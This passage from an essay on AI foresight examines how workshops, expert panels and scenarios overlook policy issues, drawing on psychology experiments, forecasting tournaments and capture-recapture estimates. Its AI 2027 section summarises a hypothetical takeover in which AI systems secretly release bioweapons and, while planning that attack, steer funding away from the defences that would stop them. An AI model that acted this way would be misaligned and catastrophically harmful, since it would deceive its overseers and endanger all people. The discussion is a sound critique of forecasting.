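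People also fall back on films even when they aren't given cards. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none in technical subjects, for *Envisioning AI futures*. The students described bad futures vividly, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. A workshop that asks similar people to write fiction will probably get many stories about robot uprisings and few questions about what to do when AI works well.

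Familiarity can also make a warning easier to dismiss. In a 2021 interview, one student mentioned the emotional bonds between people and AI in films but couldn't imagine feeling one herself. The 2013 film *Her* is about a man who falls in love with his operating system. Sci-fi Interfaces suggested in 2018 that better-informed audiences might take it as a serious warning. Fiction had depicted emotional dependence on AI years before the companion chatbot laws, but that was not enough to get anyone to write a rule.

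Finn accepts that science fiction misses far more than it predicts, and that *Star Trek* had the communicator but not spam or disinformation. The defence is that stories are for exploring and changing how people feel. *Evaluating Design Fiction* (2020) argues that there are no agreed criteria for good design fiction and that critics often judge it by standards that don't fit its purpose. This is a reasonable defence of stories, but when an organiser says that a workshop exposes gaps in rules, that claim can be tested.

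### A test with planted loopholes

A fair test would give every group the same draft rule, the same amount of time and a similar mix of officials, engineers and people whom the rule affects. Organisers would assign the groups at random to one of four tasks:

| | No opposing team | Opposing team |
|---|---|---|
| **No story** | Ordinary discussion | Attack on the rule alone |
| **Story** | Story, then discussion | Full adversarial futuring |

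This would separate the effect of the fiction from the effect of having an opponent. The opponent may well account for most of the effect, since the button that defeated the subsidy depended more on a hostile designer than on Bubbles.

Lawyers could plant ten loopholes in the draft beforehand. The share each group found would measure its recall. Lawyers can only plant loopholes they can think of, so reviewers should also judge the plausibility and importance of any others the groups find, without knowing which group found them. A second set of opponents could then attack the revised rules to test whether the repairs worked.

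### Has a workshop changed a rule?

Neither the adversarial futuring trial nor the magic workshop led to any reported rule change, and Rondeaux's essay contains proposals, not results. Lee (2025), in *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today’s Policy Discussions*, describes workshops at Georgetown University in which participants imagined futures and wrote policies for them, such as a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements. Lee says the exercise shifted participants' perspectives but names no policy that followed.

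Finn's clearest example of an effect is N Square, a group that works to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons. After working with futurists and fiction writers for several years, it reorganised itself around a broader project on global security. This changed how the organisation spends its time, but no government altered a rule, and N Square had sought out the writers itself.

The case for experiments on imagined technology is somewhat stronger. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose measuring how people behave in controlled simulations of a future technology. Their own studies of self-driving cars found that people wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. They say research of this kind informed policy recommendations and later legislation.

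Researchers could combine the two methods by building a simulated vehicle with the street cleaner's recording button and counting how many people switch it off before an argument. Participants today may not behave like future users, as Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge, but a regulator would have a number to consider alongside the story. Any effect on the law would still be hard to trace, because companies and sometimes policymakers don't disclose how they use behavioural research.

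## Why groups overlook the same things

In 1978 three psychologists asked college students why cars fail to start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each cause would explain. They worked from a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Some saw six main causes and others only three. Every version ended with "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the main causes probably didn't cover everything. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

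| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *Correct figure for "all other"* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

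Removing a cause from the diagram doesn't change how often it stops a car from starting, so "all other problems" should have absorbed its share. For the first short tree, that category should have received 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but the students gave it 14.0%. Only about 6 of the 39 percentage points that should have moved there did, or 16%, and the rest went to causes still in the diagram. In a second experiment, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

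The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. The 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 21.5%, when the correct figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing causes as ordinary people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems". A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports a milder conclusion. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

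Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a fault belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). These explanations have different remedies. A warning that the list is incomplete might correct too much trust, but it won't help people who can't think of anything to add. The students had such a warning and still gave "all other problems" too little weight.

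A list of AI risks may affect its users similarly. A funder who divides a budget using the IAPS ranking, which left 29 research areas unscored, will probably reserve little for "other". The experiment is only a loose guide, though, because nobody has a full tree of AI risks to compare the list with.

### Reading the same newspapers

Even a large panel can miss things if its members get their information from the same places, because such people tend to forget the same things. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how often 41 causes of death occurred. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, stroke and asthma.

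Two researchers then counted reports of these deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The two papers' article counts also matched closely across causes of death, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

People's estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the newspapers. Once the researchers accounted for how common each cause of death really was, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues note that readers' opinions may also influence what newspapers print. In either case, panels in Oregon and Massachusetts could work separately and both underrate diabetes.

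The deaths people underestimated tended to be undramatic and to happen one at a time. Harm from companion chatbots was similar before the first lawsuits and hearings. Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts misjudge technology, such as being slow to notice gradual harm and failing to foresee how people will respond to a safety measure. For example, dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage rose. A safety certificate for children's chatbots could conceivably lead parents to supervise their children's use less.

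### What everyone in the room already knows

Organisers often recruit people from different fields so that each can contribute something the others don't know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups use such knowledge. Students in groups of four had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities and four unattractive ones, while B and C had four of each.

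In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about only two of A's eight strengths but all four of A's weaknesses. Together, the members knew all eight strengths, so they could have reconstructed A's full profile by talking. They also knew that their information might differ.

When every member had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose candidate A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups in which the information was divided among members. Discussion hardly helped. In one version of the divided condition, the share of individuals who preferred A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% afterwards. When members later wrote down what they remembered, they recalled more of the winning candidate's strengths than they had before the discussion, although most had already read about those strengths.

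Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by how many people know each fact. If four people know a fact, any of them can mention it, but if only one person knows it, the group depends on that person to remember and mention it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The group will then hear a fact known to all four people 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but will hear a fact known to one person just 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

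The researchers expected disagreement to help, perhaps by forcing a more thorough discussion, so in 17 of the groups with divided information they arranged for half the members to favour B and half to favour C. Only two of these groups chose A. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information had at least two members who had preferred A beforehand. Seven groups is a small sample, but it suggests that adding one trade unionist or one child psychiatrist to a panel may not be enough.

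Later experiments found similar problems. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose the worse option even with money at stake. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only how much they discussed facts known to one person affected the quality of their decisions.

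Relying on shared facts can be reasonable, because something that several people know is less likely to be one person's mistake. The experimenters also designed the profiles so that the divided facts would change the answer, and a real panel can't know whether its own divided facts would do the same. But the organisers of a scan for neglected questions, unlike a panel choosing a candidate, are looking for things that few people know, so a rule that favours shared knowledge works against them. Zable and Verhulst's scan of data governance, for example, dropped anything that came up in only one workshop. The conservation scans avoid part of the problem, because participants submit issues in writing before they meet and later look into one another's.

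### Why a detailed story seems likely

People also give too much weight to a future described in detail. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

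Those answers can't both be right. Every future with an invasion and a break is also a future with a break, so the longer description can't be more likely:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The invasion seems to have made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Each event added to a story likewise makes it easier to believe, while making the whole story less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

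In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, they rated many of the futures as more likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the more flexible thinkers, who usually made better forecasts.

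Tetlock's result complicates the case for scenarios. An official who considers only one future may benefit from taking a few others more seriously, but someone who reads five vivid stories may overestimate the likelihood of all five and underestimate that of other futures. None of the five British scenarios of 2023 had AI that was tightly controlled but unsafe, so readers may have found that future harder to take seriously than the five with names and plots.

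### AI 2027 and the missing defences

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the best-known detailed story about AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its systems take over AI research and soon exceed human ability. In the "race" ending, the United States keeps going in order to beat China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pauses long enough to make its systems safer.

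Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and called the scenario "one of many possible futures". They wrote it period by period, then threw it away and started again. They also offered prizes for alternative scenarios. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for very advanced AI, but their median dates were later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there's a 50% chance that it will have arrived. It can be years after the most likely year if they also think long delays are possible.

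Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as a firm prediction, and the authors added a correction in November 2025. Kokotajlo regretted ignoring a colleague who had suggested calling it "AI 2028". Readers would probably have misread that title too, since they will take any year in a title as the predicted date.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, July 2025) republished a criticism by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin argued that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. This seemed inconsistent, because the scenario's chart of technologies includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the bad ending.

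In that ending, AI spreads a dozen biological weapons without anyone noticing. Buterin estimated that better air filtering and ventilation could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that down to about one or fewer, and the disease would die out. Buterin made similar arguments about software that finds security flaws before release and personal AI systems that help people resist manipulation. These defences wouldn't guarantee survival, but an AI that expected its attack to partly fail might decide not to try.

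Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which the team had kept simple under pressure to limit its length. But he argued that the AI systems planning the attack would also provide the main defences. Those systems could fund impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them, and no rival would be close enough behind to do the neglected work. Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, predicting that the attempt would reveal problems with the defensive strategy.

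The disagreement depends largely on whether any trustworthy AI exists outside the leading projects. Kokotajlo imagined that by 2028 the leading companies would have absorbed or crushed their competitors, but conceded that the race ending didn't really discuss this. The writers had considered the assumption that best answers Buterin, but readers couldn't examine it. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that human experts could separately list the 50 best defensive projects and check whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant.

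Kokotajlo's challenge is useful because writing out a plan exposes missing steps. But it also unfairly favours the existing story, because a critic can reasonably doubt one sequence of events without knowing which other sequence will happen. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the ending, the exchange raised a question that governments can work on now, namely which defences to install before they have to rely on a leading AI company to build them.

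### Getting the pace wrong

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised this to about 75%. Most of the events in the scenario, such as agents struggling to win wide use as personal assistants, happened roughly on schedule.

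Individual predictions missed in both directions. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. It had OpenAI earning at a rate of $18 billion a year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category raises the overall grade from 65% to 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure. They graded their own work but published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the calculation.

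Their expectations then moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, their timelines had shortened only slightly more (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

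All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The change relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall rate were 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But the surprise was in the same direction as many earlier ones.

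The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a broader test. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, to forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of their 172 questions with what happened. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI systems actually achieved:

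| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters should expect that some events they gave a 10% chance will happen, but four such events together suggest a systematic error. The four aren't independent, however, because a forecaster who misjudged how quickly language models would improve would probably have missed all of them. They therefore count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

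The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and specialists 600,000. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Assuming that everything will happen sooner than predicted would therefore be a poor general rule.

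Panels might do better to plot the existing trend before giving their own date, then explain any difference between the two. Individual participants in the tournament were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends, or even an assumption that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit simple methods, so these results don't justify ignoring experts.

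*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relationship to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100, so the results don't settle their dispute.

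Groups that underestimate the pace of AI progress can set aside a question that someone has already thought of, as happened with people's attachment to AI assistants in the British scenarios of 2023. Overestimating the pace may lead officials to spend scarce time on rules for systems that won't exist for another decade. Teams could reduce both errors by choosing a sign of progress for each postponed question and returning to the question when that sign appears, whatever the original date.

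### Whose assumptions set the agenda

Agendas also reflect what their authors want. Slovic and colleagues describe scientists who drew attention to the remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s. People first praised them for being responsible. But as frightening scenarios spread, many forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists became targets themselves and quickly regretted speaking up. AI specialists who remember such cases have a reason to keep an early worry to themselves, even if no employer asks them to.

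Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argues that policy assumptions are rarely neutral and tend to serve somebody's interests. It recommends that policymakers label each assumption, ask who benefits from it and work out what would happen if it were wrong. For example, a government that expects AI to keep improving at a steady rate should consider how its policy would turn out if progress levelled off. Recent experience suggests that it should also consider faster progress.

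It also proposes that before a government uses AI for a task, somebody should ask whether a method without AI could do the job with less risk. A company selling an AI system has little reason to raise this, and neither does an official whose job is to promote AI. The question requires no foresight, but a group can easily fail to ask it if everyone in the meeting was invited to talk about AI. Still, an assumption isn't false just because someone benefits from it. Safety researchers gain funding when people worry about AI, and the worry may still be justified.

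Shared beliefs can narrow an agenda even when nobody stands to gain. In 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts about AI:

- *The Problem*, from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, treats advanced AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to be able to halt it.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, treats technology as the source of nearly all progress and regulation as an obstacle.
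- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on existing injustices and on communities' right to refuse harmful systems.

People focused on extinction favour central control, accelerationists reject rules, and some critics of AI think reform is futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of these groups treats the future as largely settled, and so sees some policies as not worth discussing.

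The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The study analyses only one text for each group, and manifestos are usually more extreme than the views of their sympathisers. According to the researchers, DAIR believes that people can reshape or reject AI, which is not a fatalistic view. MIRI's call for an off switch also assumes that governments can still change what happens. The study also doesn't trace any law to one of the texts.

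The comparison is more useful for checking a list of questions. Barnett and Scher's list, for example, left out companion chatbots. A group like DAIR would probably have included more questions about workers and surveillance and fewer about AI agents that collude. Organisers could ask people from each camp to write their own lists before seeing anyone else's, then look for questions that appear on only one list.

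### Estimating how many questions are missing

Comparing two separate lists can also give a rough estimate of how many questions both groups missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch another batch and check what share is marked. If 40% of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

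Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one panel lists 40 important AI issues, a second panel lists 30, and 12 issues are on both lists. The first panel found 12 of the second panel's 30 issues, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the issues that exist, its 40 issues imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the panels have listed 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different issues, so an estimated 42 remain:

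| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the first list** | 12 | 28 |
| **Not on the first list** | 18 | 42 (estimated) |

With lists this short, chance has a large effect. A common correction, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives (41 × 31) ÷ 13 − 1 ≈ 97. The usual margin of error runs from about 65 to 129, so the number of missing issues could be anywhere from 7 to 71, even if every assumption behind the method holds.

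The most important assumption is that finding an issue doesn't make one panel more likely to share it with the other. Panels that think alike break this assumption even if they never speak to each other. Suppose there really are 100 issues, of which 50 are prominent and 50 obscure. The first panel finds 70% of the prominent issues and 10% of the obscure ones, which gives 35 + 5 = 40. The second finds 50% and 10%, which gives 25 + 5 = 30. The lists are as long as before, but the expected overlap is larger:

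50 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 17.5 + 0.5 = 18

The estimated total falls to (40 × 30) ÷ 18 ≈ 67. The panels have listed 52 different issues, so they would conclude that about 15 are missing. In fact 48 are missing, and about 40 of those are obscure. Agreement on the prominent issues has made the lists look much more complete than they are. The estimate also leaves out any issue that neither panel could have found, perhaps because nobody has written about it.

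Panels with different specialities can produce the opposite error. A panel of chip engineers and a panel of teachers may have only 4 issues in common, which raises the estimate to 300. Some of that increase would come from who was asked rather than from how many issues remain to be found. Organisers should give both panels the same broad question and recruit a mixture of people for each.

The estimate also depends on how the organiser decides that two issues are the same. Merging different issues from the two lists under one heading increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while failing to recognise the same issue in different wording raises it. People who don't know which panel wrote which issue should do the matching, and the organisers should publish the estimate under both a strict and a loose matching rule.

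Software engineers have used this method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. Each inspector's list counts as one catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) summarises how researchers tried it. Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 design reviews, but nobody knew how many defects those designs had. Briand and colleagues reinserted 15 to 29 known defects into each of their requirements documents, so they could check the estimates against the correct number.

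Capture-recapture, a method designed for wildlife, has had mixed results at best when used to estimate software defects. In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) warned that the method's assumptions don't match design reviews, and used simulations to study the consequences. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, cites two studies as showing that such estimates are "far too unreliable". According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors. AI questions are harder to count than software defects, so estimates from two panels will probably be worse than those from two inspectors.

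The calculation is still worth doing because it takes a few minutes and organisers otherwise have no number. When the panels have similar backgrounds, the result is probably a minimum. A large estimate is a good reason to pay for a third panel. A small one is much weaker evidence that the search is finished, so before stopping, organisers should check how many of the shared issues had already been in the news.
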